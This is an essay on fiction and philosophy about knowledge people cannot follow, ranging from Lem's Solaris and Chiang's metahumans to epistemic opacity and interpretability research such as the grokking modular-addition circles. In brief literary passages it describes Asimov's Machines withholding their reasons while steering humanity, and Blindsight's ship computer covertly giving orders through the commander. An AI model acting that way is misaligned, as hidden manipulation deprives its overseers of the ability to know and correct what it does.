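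Her theory is also hard to refute. She assumes that the Machines do not make mistakes, so she would take any further error as confirmation that they had a plan. She does have some evidence in who lost their positions and how little they suffered. But if a Machine really began to fail, she could explain that in the same way, and Byerley could not prove her wrong.

Asimov Reviews considers the story a fitting climax to the book, but weak and largely uninteresting because nothing happens in it. The lack of action suits the premise, because once the Machines have taken charge, the characters have little to do except interview one another and guess.

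### An answer without a question

Golem says in his lecture that the answers people get depend on the questions they ask. Douglas Adams based a famous joke on the same idea in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a 1978 BBC radio series that became a novel in 1979. Hyperintelligent beings build a computer named Deep Thought and ask it for the answer to life, the universe and everything, which it needs seven and a half million years to work out. When two philosophers worry that the computer will put them out of work, it suggests that they make a living in the meantime by disagreeing in public about what its answer will be.

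In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the computer Deep Thought announces that the answer to life, the universe and everything is forty-two. It tells the crowd that it has checked the result very thoroughly, and suggests the problem is that its builders have never known what the question was.

None of the four barriers quite fits. The answer is very short, and a child has the training and concepts to read it. But the builders cannot say what would have made it forty-three, or what else in the universe depends on it. They also cannot verify it, because they don't know what question it answers, so they have only the computer's assurance that it is correct.

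The machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is nearly the reverse. Mathematicians have known exactly what the question is since 1859, and a program has checked the answer line by line, but they do not understand how the proof gets from one to the other. Deep Thought's builders would be closer to that position if they had asked a narrower question, because asking about "everything" left the machine to decide what would count as an answer.

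In the novel, a better computer can find the missing question. Deep Thought designs one, the Earth, which includes its living inhabitants as part of its machinery and needs ten million years to finish. Alien road builders demolish it five minutes too early. In Adams's later novel *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982), a character who can speak only the truth explains that nobody can know both the question and the answer in the same universe. The obstacle, which was bad timing in the earlier novel, is now a limit in principle that applies to everyone, including machines.

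Readers have looked for hidden meanings in the number, from binary codes to base-thirteen arithmetic. Adams told fans online in 1993 that it was a joke. He had wanted an ordinary, smallish number, looked out at his garden and decided that forty-two would do. Like the builders, these readers mistakenly assumed that an answer given with enough confidence must have a reason behind it.

### Conversation with nobody there

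The stories of Golem, the Machines and Deep Thought let readers assume that these machines understand what they say. Peter Watts dropped that assumption in *Blindsight* (2006), a novel about first contact with aliens. Classics of Science Fiction (2026) traces the novel's main idea to Searle's Chinese Room. The spaceship *Theseus* approaches a huge alien object, which greets the ship by name in English and calls itself Rorschach. It has learned the language from human broadcasts.

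The ship's linguist, who shares her brain with several other personalities, grows suspicious of how smoothly the conversation goes. One of them sends Rorschach an ambiguous sentence about cousins who lie about the family tree. Rorschach shows no sign of noticing the ambiguity and says it would like to know about this tree. The crew decide that it is matching patterns of words without knowing what they mean.

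The crew's test is weaker than they think. People often ignore an ambiguity and ask a polite question about the part they understood. A present-day chatbot could list all the readings, but for Searle that would not settle whether it understands them. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, Watts never confirms the crew's verdict.

The aliens can nevertheless build and navigate structures that the crew cannot explain, and they interfere with what human visitors see and feel. On an ability-based account of understanding, they could understand a great deal about physics and nervous systems without understanding a word of the English they produce. Watts's premise differs from Searle's because the man in Searle's room is fully conscious and lacks only an understanding of Chinese, whereas Watts imagined beings that have no consciousness and are better off without it. *If we're not in pain, we're not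 alive*, a MetaFilter post about Watts, quotes a passage that taunts readers about the consciousness they are so proud of: "Do you even know what it's for?"

The aliens also fail to understand humans. Human broadcasts are full of people talking about themselves. The narrator comes to suspect that, to an intelligence without a self, such talk would look like an elaborate signal with no content, which wastes the effort of whoever tries to decode it. Rorschach would then have reason to treat it as an attack. On this reading, the aliens, for all their intelligence, lack a concept that every human child has.

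The narrator, Siri Keeton, is the novel's other Chinese Room. Scientists in his world have altered their brains and bodies so much that unaltered people cannot follow their work. Siri is a "Synthesist" who observes these scientists and turns their results into something people on Earth can use. Seliger's *My Amazon review of Peter Watts's Blindsight* quotes Siri's description of his profession as "the crossbred progeny of profilers and proof assistants and information theorists". Proof assistants are programs, such as Lean, that check each step of a proof without understanding its point.

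Siri does not understand the specialists' results either. He relies instead on patterns in what they say and how they behave. *Network Ecologies* connects this with an operation he had at eight, when surgeons removed half his brain to stop his epilepsy and he lost his feeling for the people around him. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Blindsight*, he is almost incapable of empathy but has a savant's ability to model people and predict what they will do.

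Watts's *Blindsight* ends with doubts about whether that is good enough. The ship's commander, a vampire from a revived species cleverer than humans, attacks Siri without warning. He apparently wants to shock Siri out of his detachment, because people at home will not believe a report that means nothing to the person giving it. Siri later discovers that the ship's computer has been giving orders through the commander. It explains that people dislike taking orders from machines and are happier this way. Asimov's Machines stay silent for almost the same reason, though Calvin, unlike Siri, finds this comforting.

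### Four stories, different barriers

| Work | Who fails to understand what | Barrier | Could anyone cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Golem XIV* | People cannot understand Golem's thought, and Golem cannot understand Honest Annie's | The structure of the mind itself | Only by rebuilding the mind, with no guarantee of surviving |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | People do not know where the Machines are leading them | Too much data, and reasons that the Machines withhold | In part, since Calvin works out their motive |
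| *The Hitchhiker's Guide* | Deep Thought's builders do not know what "forty-two" answers | A missing question | Perhaps in the 1979 novel, but not after the 1982 sequel |
| *Blindsight* | Rorschach may not understand its own words, and Siri does not grasp the results he relays | No awareness behind the words; for Siri and his public, missing training and concepts | Unclear for Rorschach; people can alter their brains to follow the specialists |

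Only Lem made the barrier a permanent limit of the human brain, and even he allowed that people could overcome it by changing their brains. Watts's specialists have already altered themselves in a similar way, which has created a new gap between them and everyone else. If some people rebuilt themselves to follow a machine, the rest would still need someone to tell them what it had found.

Three of the works include such a go-between. Creve edits Golem's lectures out of affection and leaves out what nobody could follow. Calvin has never seen the Machines' calculations, but she could say what they would do if another group threatened them, so by the test of what-if questions she understands something about them. For most of the voyage, Siri could accurately pass on a specialist's finding without knowing what would follow if it were false.

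## How has fiction imagined a science that people can no longer follow?

In a very short story by the American writer Ted Chiang, every human scientist has a job like Siri's. "Catching crumbs from the table" appeared in *Nature* in June 2000. Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. The story is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. The editor notes that no one has submitted a report of original research in 25 years, and asks what human scientists are still for.

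### Scientists who interpret science

"Metahumans" now make the discoveries. As embryos, before their brains began to form, they received a gene therapy that made their brains compatible with digital neural transfer (DNT), which delivers findings directly to the brain. As metahumans took over experimental research, they published almost everything through DNT, leaving journals with second-hand accounts in human language. The gap widened because people without DNT could not fully grasp earlier results or use the tools that new research required, while metahumans kept improving DNT and relying on it more. Eventually even the most brilliant humans found these accounts puzzling.

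Some scientists have given up. The rest have turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of difficult texts such as scripture. Many study the terabytes of translated metahuman papers, which are cryptic but presumably not entirely wrong. Others take metahuman devices apart, hoping to learn the physical principles rather than to make copies. A few study metahuman laboratories from a distance. They argue about why a huge machine under the Gobi Desert emits neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. They detect the neutrinos with a portable instrument that metahumans built and that humans don't understand either.

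This research does make progress. A scholar named Humphries deciphered some ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue matching, and experiments have confirmed the reading. If a human researcher can also use it to predict and explain how a different pair of tissues would react, she understands something that only metahumans understood before. For this subject at least, people could cross the barrier with enough work. But metahumans had a ten-year head start and are still doing research, so the backlog grows while people work through it.

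Chiang's superior minds are genetically altered humans rather than machines, which makes the interpreters' task easier in some ways. Nobody in the story doubts that metahumans understand their own science, so a reader stuck on a passage can assume that it made sense to whoever wrote it. Mathematicians facing the machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis cannot assume that. Metahumans also have human parents and can still translate their findings, however badly, into a language they share with their readers. But a machine would be easier to study, because engineers can copy it, look inside it and run it again with one thing changed, while Chiang's scientists can take apart only what metahumans make.

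In the story, adults cannot become metahumans, but they can choose a therapy that makes their child one. The new science is therefore within reach of humans as a species but closed to anyone already born without the treatment. Parents who choose the therapy must either let the child use DNT and watch the child become incomprehensible to them, or withhold DNT, which is a terrible deprivation for a metahuman. Almost nobody chooses the therapy any more.

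Critics in the story call hermeneutics a waste of time. They compare it to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were readily available. The editor replies that humans and metahumans are not competing, because there is plenty for everyone. The editor also reassures readers that people may notice applications that metahumans overlook, since metahumans have little reason to think about human concerns, and that the inventors of the technologies that made metahumans possible were no smarter than the journal's readers.

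The consolation about inventors is weak, because people who build a telescope do not necessarily understand everything later astronomers see through it. The point about overlooked applications is better, because deciding which questions matter to people is a different task from answering them. But the editor undermines it with his example of a therapy that would let adults gradually upgrade their minds to match a metahuman's. If it worked, those who took it would understand the new science, but they would no longer be the kind of scientist the editorial defends. Golem advised its listeners to make much the same change.

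Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, read the story as one about power as well as interpretation, and ask who gets to produce knowledge. The editor's calm does depend on who holds that power, because human culture is safe in the story when metahumans have no use for anything humans own. If that changed, nothing the interpreters have learned would protect them.

### An ocean and its library

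Unlike Chiang's interpreters, the researchers in Lem's *Solaris* (1961) don't know whether they are reading anything. The planet Solaris circles two suns, and calculations showed that its orbit could not last, but measurements showed it holding steady. Researchers found that the ocean, a single jelly-like mass covering almost the whole planet, somehow controls its path. The biologists thought the ocean was a primitive organism, like one monstrous cell, while the physicists and astronomers thought that anything able to steer a planet must be extraordinarily advanced.

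Kris Kelvin spends part of the novel reading in the library of a research station above the ocean. Early researchers had lowered electronic instruments into the ocean, which altered some of them and reproduced parts of others. The instruments recorded huge numbers of signals. Mathematicians found patterns in the signals that resembled the physics of matter and energy, and concluded that they were overhearing fragments of an endless monologue about the universe. Others dismissed this as a modern myth. The researchers could never settle the matter because no two experiments gave the same result. The same stimulus might produce an overwhelming burst of activity or complete silence, and after two years the ocean stopped responding to most of what they did.

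The scientists went on describing the ocean. One standard work assigns it to a type, a class and a category, although it is the only known specimen. Lem wrote in 2002 that the novel's scientists could describe the strange structures rising from the ocean with mathematical precision but could not understand them. He attributed the library to more than a hundred years of such effort. Kelvin counts 78 years of research without one indisputable conclusion. To him, the research is like wandering through a library of books in an unknown script, where only the colours of the bindings are familiar.

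Descriptions of nature are usually useful because nature repeats itself. Astronomers recorded the positions of the planets for centuries before anyone could explain them, and the records helped because the planets' movements repeated. Without repetition, a precise record of what the ocean did one day cannot help researchers predict what it will do on another, and they cannot find out what would have happened if they had changed something.

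Attempts to use the ocean failed as well. A foundation offered a huge prize for a way to tap its energy. Scientists shipped samples to Earth and tried every method of preserving them, but the samples all decayed into a light metallic ash. As hope faded, the research got worse. Kelvin believes that every generation produces about the same number of brilliant people, and that they go into fields where the prospects look new. After the founders died, collectors and compilers took over. Many of them decided that the ocean was senile or dying, and Kelvin compares them to rejected suitors taking revenge.

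This history allows several explanations of the failure. The ocean may be beyond any human mind. It may be intelligible, but impossible to study properly with only one specimen and no repeatable experiments. The field may have lost its best people too early, or some of the ocean's activity may have no meaning. Lem had no doubt that the first explanation was right. HiLobrow's *Semiopunk (11)* quotes his 1989 remark that the ocean's activity seems rational but that its meaning is beyond human reach. Lem could decide this because he invented the ocean, but Kelvin has only the library, which would look much the same under any of these explanations.

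The ocean, meanwhile, makes more progress with people than they make with it. It sends each crew member a living copy of someone from a memory he has tried to suppress. Kelvin's visitor is Harey, a woman he loved, who killed herself years before. The crew respond by recording the electrical activity of Kelvin's brain and beaming it into the ocean with X-rays. Sartorius, one of the scientists, inspects the lines on the film as if he could read Kelvin's thoughts in them. But the crew cannot read the message they are sending, and they do not know how the ocean will interpret it.

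*Unspeakable Otherness* (Doubinsky, 2022) treats Lem's *Solaris* as a study of how people's tools for knowing and communicating fail. The ocean may not understand people either, since it is unclear whether it knows how the visitors it creates affect the crew. It could reproduce Harey in detail without knowing what grief is, or that the crew are more than patterns to copy. Lem said that one should not call the ocean either thinking or non-thinking.

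### Using what nobody can read

In Lem's later novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), the scientists study a signal that does repeat, a stream of neutrinos from space. People discover it by accident, when recordings of it sold as random numbers turn out to repeat. The American government gathers experts at a secret site in the Nevada desert to decode it. Peter Hogarth, a mathematician who joins them, narrates the novel.

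Hogarth proves early on that the signal has a closed structure, as if it described a process that returns to its own starting point, but he cannot say what the process is. Other teams treat a small part of the signal as a recipe and make a slimy substance that draws its energy from nuclear reactions. One team calls it Frog Eggs and another Lord of the Flies. The stream of neutrinos also makes it slightly easier for large molecules that life needs to form.

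Hogarth's colleagues produce a substance by treating a passage of the signal as a recipe, but he comes to doubt that this proves they have read it correctly. The senders may have meant the passage as something else, and the substance may be an accident of how human chemists chose to carry it out. He compares his colleagues to ants that find a dead philosopher and make good use of the body. Some scientists suspect that the signal is a natural process and that nobody sent it. In Chiang's story, experiments could confirm Humphries's reading because everyone agreed that the papers were about tissue matching. Hogarth's colleagues have nothing to compare their substance with, so producing it doesn't show whether they have understood any of the signal.

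Their ignorance is also dangerous. Hogarth and a physicist, Donald Prothero, suspect that the substance could instantly transfer the force of a nuclear explosion to a distant place, which would destroy the balance between the superpowers. They test the idea in secret and find that the effect is too inaccurate over long distances to make a weapon, which they could not have known beforehand.

In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), by the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, aliens stop briefly on Earth without leaving a message. Their visit creates six contaminated Zones full of peculiar objects, which smugglers known as stalkers risk their lives to bring out and sell. Valentine Pillman, a physicist, suggests that the visit may have been like a family's picnic in the countryside. After the family leaves, animals creep out of the woods and find oil, a spark plug, sweet wrappers and a dropped penknife.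 On this view, the aliens did not intend the objects for anyone.

People still use some of these objects. One kind is an everlasting battery that powers cars. Scientists know the conditions under which these batteries multiply by dividing, like cells, but they cannot build one or explain how it works. Pillman compares humanity to a monkey that has learned that a red button brings a banana and a white button brings an orange, but does not know how to get fruit without the buttons or what the buttons have to do with fruit. He is also sure that in most cases people are hammering nails with microscopes. Because the nails go in, the users have no hint that the tool could do anything better.

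Not knowing what a thing is for is different from not knowing how it works. Archaeologists can explain how Roman metalworkers cast hollow bronze dodecahedra, small twelve-sided objects with holes in their faces, but still argue about what people did with them. No one knows how the Zone's batteries work or what they were for. A scientist who worked out the physics would understand the batteries even if she never learned their makers' purpose, and she could then produce the same power without relying on the ones found in the Zone.

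### Knowledge that grows like apples

In his non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem argued that science would grow beyond what scientists could keep up with, even without aliens. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. The number of scientists was doubling every ten years, but the number of discoveries only every thirty, so each discovery required more scientists than the last. At that pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist within about fifty years. Since that cannot happen, Lem expected growth to slow sharply within thirty to seventy years. He called this limit the information barrier, or the "megabyte bomb".

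Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) describes the barrier as the point at which human brains can no longer interpret the flood of information. That is part of Lem's case, but the calculation is about having too few researchers to investigate everything worthwhile, so that somebody would have to choose. Lem compared this with a lottery of a million tickets, a thousand of which win. Anyone who buys every ticket is sure of the prizes, but someone who buys half might miss them all, although this is practically impossible if the tickets are chosen at random. Science faces this danger because nobody chooses research at random. Governments and universities tend to favour the same promising fields, and Lem feared that the most useful discoveries would lie outside them.

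Lem thought artificial scientists would only postpone the problem, because their number cannot grow for ever either. He considered two more radical remedies. One was an "intelligence amplifier", a machine that would do for the mind what a crane does for muscles. Lem pointed out that a man can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the mathematics his brain performs to do it. In the same way, a "black box" could turn problems into solutions even if nobody, including its builder, knew how. He added that people would remain ignorant mainly because they had no need to find out, not because they couldn't. The machine would therefore be epistemically opaque, but not essentially so.

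Trained neural networks fit this description well, though Lem was wrong about how engineers would make them. He believed that no algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, could program a black box, so he looked to chemical solutions and colonies of single-celled animals instead. Engineers now train networks on ordinary computer chips with a fairly simple algorithm, and only the trained network is hard to understand.

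Lem's other remedy was to grow theories without using a brain, human or electronic. He argued that people can consciously handle only a few variables at once. A downhill skier controls far more than a mathematician does, but does so automatically. Lem did not think working in groups would help, because no "choir of scientists" can have an insight that none of its members has. Heidari and Mohseni would disagree, since they accept that a group can understand something together that no member fully understands alone. Lem would answer that the subjects groups can understand this way are easy to divide up. In a living body or a society, many things affect one another at the same time, and experts who each understand one part may miss how the parts interact.

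An "information farm" would work roughly as follows:

1. Chemists make trillions of large molecules whose growth can stand for the course of some natural event.
2. At each stage a device that Lem called a sieve measures the real event and keeps only the molecules that have predicted its state correctly.
3. The survivors for many events of the same kind become the models for a new generation of molecules, which must reproduce their behaviour while leaving out some of the variables.
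4. Molecules that leave out something important go wrong, and the sieve removes them. Those that remain share only what matters to every event of that kind, which makes them a theory of it.

The farm could then repeat the process with whole theories to produce more general ones. Lem expected that people could translate the results into a language they understood. This is the least secure step, because the sieve selects molecules for correct predictions, not for ease of explanation. Leaving out variables should help, since a theory with fewer of them is usually simpler. But if a subject depends on hundreds of variables at once, the best molecule will include them all, and a translation may be as cryptic as the ones in Chiang's journal.

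Lem compared the person who runs such a farm to a gardener who plants a tree and picks the apples without caring how the tree made them. He wrote that scientists regard that attitude as a sin, but he expected them to change their minds. Lem.pl's *Summa Technologiae* page quotes him as saying that the book's texts were "not necessarily prophecies". He compared the book to a guide to climbing in the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak.

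### Predicting without understanding

The gardener can also predict that this tree will bear apples in autumn. Lem devised a game to show how far prediction can get without understanding. One player, called Nature, sits in a closed room and holds up pairs of numbers at the window. The other, called the Scientist, has to find the rule behind them. Nature chooses operations from a list, largely at will, and one operation depends on whether his ear itches. He must also follow strict orders, such as always putting a zero next to an odd digit in at least one of the two numbers. After a while the Scientist can predict the zero every time. He may decide that Nature likes zeros, and he can't learn otherwise from the numbers.

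Lem concluded that a successful theory need not match any hidden reality behind what people observe. He thought the theoretical terms in physics are like rungs on a ladder that people climb to reach something useful, and that it makes no sense to ask what the rungs mean in themselves. He held that people explain a thing by comparing it to something familiar, so when nothing familiar resembles it, only the mathematics remains. If he was right, a machine whose predictions always came true would leave people with nothing further to understand.

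His own game suggests otherwise. If someone cancels the order about zeros, a Scientist who knew about the order would expect zeros to become rare, while one who believed that Nature liked zeros would wrongly expect them to continue. Both had predicted perfectly until then, but only the first had grasped what the zeros depended on. Grasping this does not require the order to resemble anything familiar, and de Regt likewise separates understanding from familiarity.

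The Strugatskys describe a crueller case, in which people who lived near a Zone when the aliens came, and later moved away, seem to make accidents and deaths more common wherever they settle. The statistics are convincing enough for the authorities to ban further moves. But Pillman has no idea how a person could cause such things, and this frightens him more than anything else about the Zones. The officials can predict that another family's move would lead to deaths, but not whether it would be safe for the family to live alone in a desert, or how long the danger will last.

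Redrick Schuhart, the stalker at the centre of the novel, knows less physics than Pillman but is better at handling some of the traps inside the Zone. In certain unmarked spots, gravity is strong enough to crush a man. Red throws metal nuts ahead of him and watches how they fall. If one drops too sharply, he knows that anyone who stepped there would be crushed, and that a path a little to the side may be safe. He cannot explain why gravity behaves like this, but he understands that the way a nut falls depends on the gravity at that spot, and he can use this to work out what to do in a place where he has never been.

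## Why can people not see how a machine reaches its answer, and does it matter?

Red has to learn about the Zone's gravity from a safe distance, by throwing nuts into it. Engineers studying a neural network, by contrast, can read every weight, record every number it computes, and run it on the same input as often as they like. Even so, they usually cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another.

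### What makes a process opaque

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Humphreys (2009) described this problem for simulations, which calculate step by step how something like the weather will develop. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all.

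Both definitions depend on who is looking. The same program can be opaque to a doctor and clear to the engineer who wrote it. How final essential opacity is depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that it is logically possible for a person to check every step of a vast computation. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Humphreys had practical limits in mind, such as time, money and computing power. On that reading, a simulation is essentially opaque to people because nobody lives long enough to go through it, even if they have every concept they need. Humphreys allowed that such opacity could disappear. Scientists run many simulations because they cannot solve the underlying equations exactly, and an exact solution would spare them the long calculation.

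Even reading every step might not help. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which discusses simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, uses a broader notion of opacity that covers this case. It counts a simulation as opaque if its modellers are unsure why it works, however many steps it takes.

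Humphreys thought that computers had pushed people away from the centre of science. A telescope shows an astronomer more of the sky but leaves the reasoning to her. Computational methods take over some of the reasoning, and Humphreys regarded them as a higher authority than people in a growing number of fields. The "anthropocentric predicament" is his name for the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. For the near future he expected a "hybrid scenario", in which people still use the results, so the methods have to suit both people and computers. In an "automated scenario", machines would do all the science, and their methods would not have to suit human minds.

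In later work, Humphreys extended the idea to neural networks, whose internal representations are built by the computer. A psychiatrist who measures the thickness of the cortex on a brain scan can explain why she chose that measurement, but a network constructs its own measurements from the pixels with no such explanation. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic. In Ratti's view, control comes in degrees, and scientists gain more of it as they become better able to establish that a system meets the standards of their field and to trace how it works. Ratti also thinks they keep control over parts of the work that Humphreys neglected.

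It also helps to ask what exactly someone fails to see. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things a person may know about a system:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the system follows. Climate models often lack it, because programmers add local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in theory, until the model no longer matches the tidy plan on paper.
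- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries the algorithm out. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the memory of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could find that fault by reading the program.

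Creel argues that people can have any of these without the others. Engineers can trace a photograph through the thousands of units in a trained network, at least a smaller one, and arrive at the same classification as the machine. But they do not know what procedure the training has produced, so they lack functional transparency.

### A network that adds by turning

Researchers have recovered the whole procedure for a few very small networks. The best-known case is addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as the hours do on a clock. The ordinary sum of 100 and 50 is 150, which is 37 more than 113, so

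100 + 50 = 37 (mod 113).

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They gave it each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. At first the network was right about the sums it had seen and wrong about most others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it rapidly became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

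Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by turning. On the simplest circle of this kind, the step from one number to the next is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, and the sum goes as follows:

1. The number 100 becomes an angle of 318.6 degrees, and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees.
2. Turning through both angles makes 477.9 degrees.
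3. A full turn of 360 degrees leads back to the start, so this is the same position as 117.9 degrees.
4. The number at that position is 37.

The circle takes care of starting again after 112, which is the awkward part of the task. The network does the turning with arithmetic. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them according to two rules from school trigonometry:

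cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large as those on the simplest circle. On the first of the five, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.77 and 0.34, and their sines are 0.64 and 0.94. The first rule gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94), or about −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3 degrees, where 37 lies on this circle.

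To choose an answer, the network compares the result with every number from 0 to 112. Each circle gives a candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add and w is that circle's step size. The correct answer scores 1 and every other number scores less. On the first circle, 45 is only about three degrees from the correct answer, 37, and scores 0.998, so that circle barely separates them. On the second circle, 45 is almost opposite 37. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

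People easily see patterns that are not there, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by altering the network. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to the circles, the network did no better than chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than before. Their formulas described 433 of the network's 512 units well, and replacing those units' outputs with the formulas' values left the network just as accurate.

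They could also see that the circles took shape gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while the network still failed on new sums. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training cleared away the memorised answers. Anyone who watched only the test scores would have thought the network was learning nothing for most of that time.

Nobody teaches children to add like this, but people could understand the method because they already had all the concepts, including the trigonometry, which mathematicians had known for centuries. Nanda and colleagues could say what the answer depended on and what would happen if someone removed a part, which is what understanding the procedure requires. So the network, though opaque to everyone at first, was not essentially opaque.

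In a related case, the obstacle was the researchers' choice of tool. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and earlier analyses found them using every frequency, which suggested that their method was messier and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the use of a mathematical tool designed for addition. The version suited to multiplication revealed a simple pattern, in which the network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does.

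A smaller example uses arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. The successive powers of 3 are then 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Any two of these numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5. A network that seems alien may therefore be using a method that people know but have not thought to look for.

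The circles have turned up elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network trained on sums presented as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes the earlier finding that changing the training settings can lead networks to qualitatively different methods for the same sums. Researchers who have decoded one network therefore cannot assume that the next one works the same way.

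### From one sum to a language model

Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a network that does one kind of sum, and they noted that larger models use more and larger mechanisms. In a language model, researchers mostly look for "features", which are patterns of activity across many units that track something in the text, such as a place or a programming error. The same units take part in many features, which is one reason researchers learn so little from looking at a single unit.

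*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) surveys this research. In 2024 researchers identified millions of features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model does, as a representation must, rather than merely accompanying mentions of the bridge. Another feature responded to trains, ferries and tunnels, and also to wormholes.

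A list of features is far from a full account like the one for addition. Beckmann and Queloz describe the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many striking results but little agreement about methods or basic concepts. They also point out that a large model runs many mechanisms side by side. Some reproduce memorised text, others use rough statistical shortcuts, and a few apply general principles. Finding a mechanism that applies a general principle therefore does not show that the model used it to produce a particular answer.

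### Is a good record enough?

People rely on many things they cannot explain, and Durán and Formanek think this can be justified. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable one is luck.

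Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computers and call it "computational reliabilism". Scientists can justifiably believe a simulation's results without following its steps, provided they have reason to think it is reliable. They can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can compare it with models built on different assumptions, as one team did with two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. They can also consider its past successes and failures and, as weaker evidence, the judgment of experts. Each of these methods must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends.

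A machine's record of success can help people verify its answers without understanding them, but the record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Nautilus describes a program that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk. It found that patients with asthma did better than others, which was true only because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. The program would have passed any test on the old records, but a hospital that used its prediction to give these patients less care could have put them in danger.

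Durán and Formanek could reply that "reliable" means reliable for the intended use, and that a doctor's expert judgment should have exposed the problem. But a doctor can object to a rule only if she can see it. The asthma rule came from a program whose rules people could read. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who worked on the project, concluded that their neural networks must have learned the same thing in a form nobody could read.

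Creel gives another case in which the record does not help. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists have considered using neural networks to choose which ones to keep. If a network discarded evidence of a new particle, later measurements could not reveal the mistake, because the data would be gone. Creel concludes that scientists should keep trying to make such systems transparent, even if only in part.

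The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that when people can't use a model to understand the world, the main reason is a lack of evidence linking the model to the world, rather than the model's opacity. A network that sorts photographs of moles can help doctors understand skin cancer because they already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with the disease. Where nobody has such evidence, examining the network's inner workings would not provide it.

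The asthma rule supports Sullivan. It was readable but still gave the wrong idea of how asthma affects pneumonia, and the fact that corrected it was about the hospital, which nobody could have found inside the program. But evidence has to be about a particular link, and when a network is opaque, people may not know which link it is using. Ratti mentions networks that classify medical images as cancerous or healthy using non-medical information accidentally left in the picture. The doctors' excellent evidence about tumours would then be irrelevant. Sullivan partly allows for this, since she accepts that people must know in broad terms what a model is doing. How much detail they need probably depends on how many ways there are to get the right answer for the wrong reason.

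### Should people expect to follow?

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, argued in 2020 that prediction and understanding are diverging. The institute summarises his essay as saying that mathematical models and instruments such as telescopes used to deepen people's understanding, whereas neural networks often predict well in ways nobody can explain. Mind Matters (2020) quotes his conclusion that people must now choose which kind of knowledge matters more. Evans and Duede argue similarly in *After science* that control is beginning to exceed understanding and may sometimes be possible without it.

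The addition network suggests that people can sometimes have both prediction and understanding. The network learned to predict first, and researchers then gained understanding by studying it. A good predictor can also make understanding easier, because scientists can use it to test thousands of hypothetical cases that would be slow or expensive to test by experiment. Krakauer hoped that the best future knowledge would combine the two. His worry still applies in another form, because training a network takes far less human effort than explaining it. Predictions can therefore accumulate faster than people can make sense of them, as they do in Chiang's story.

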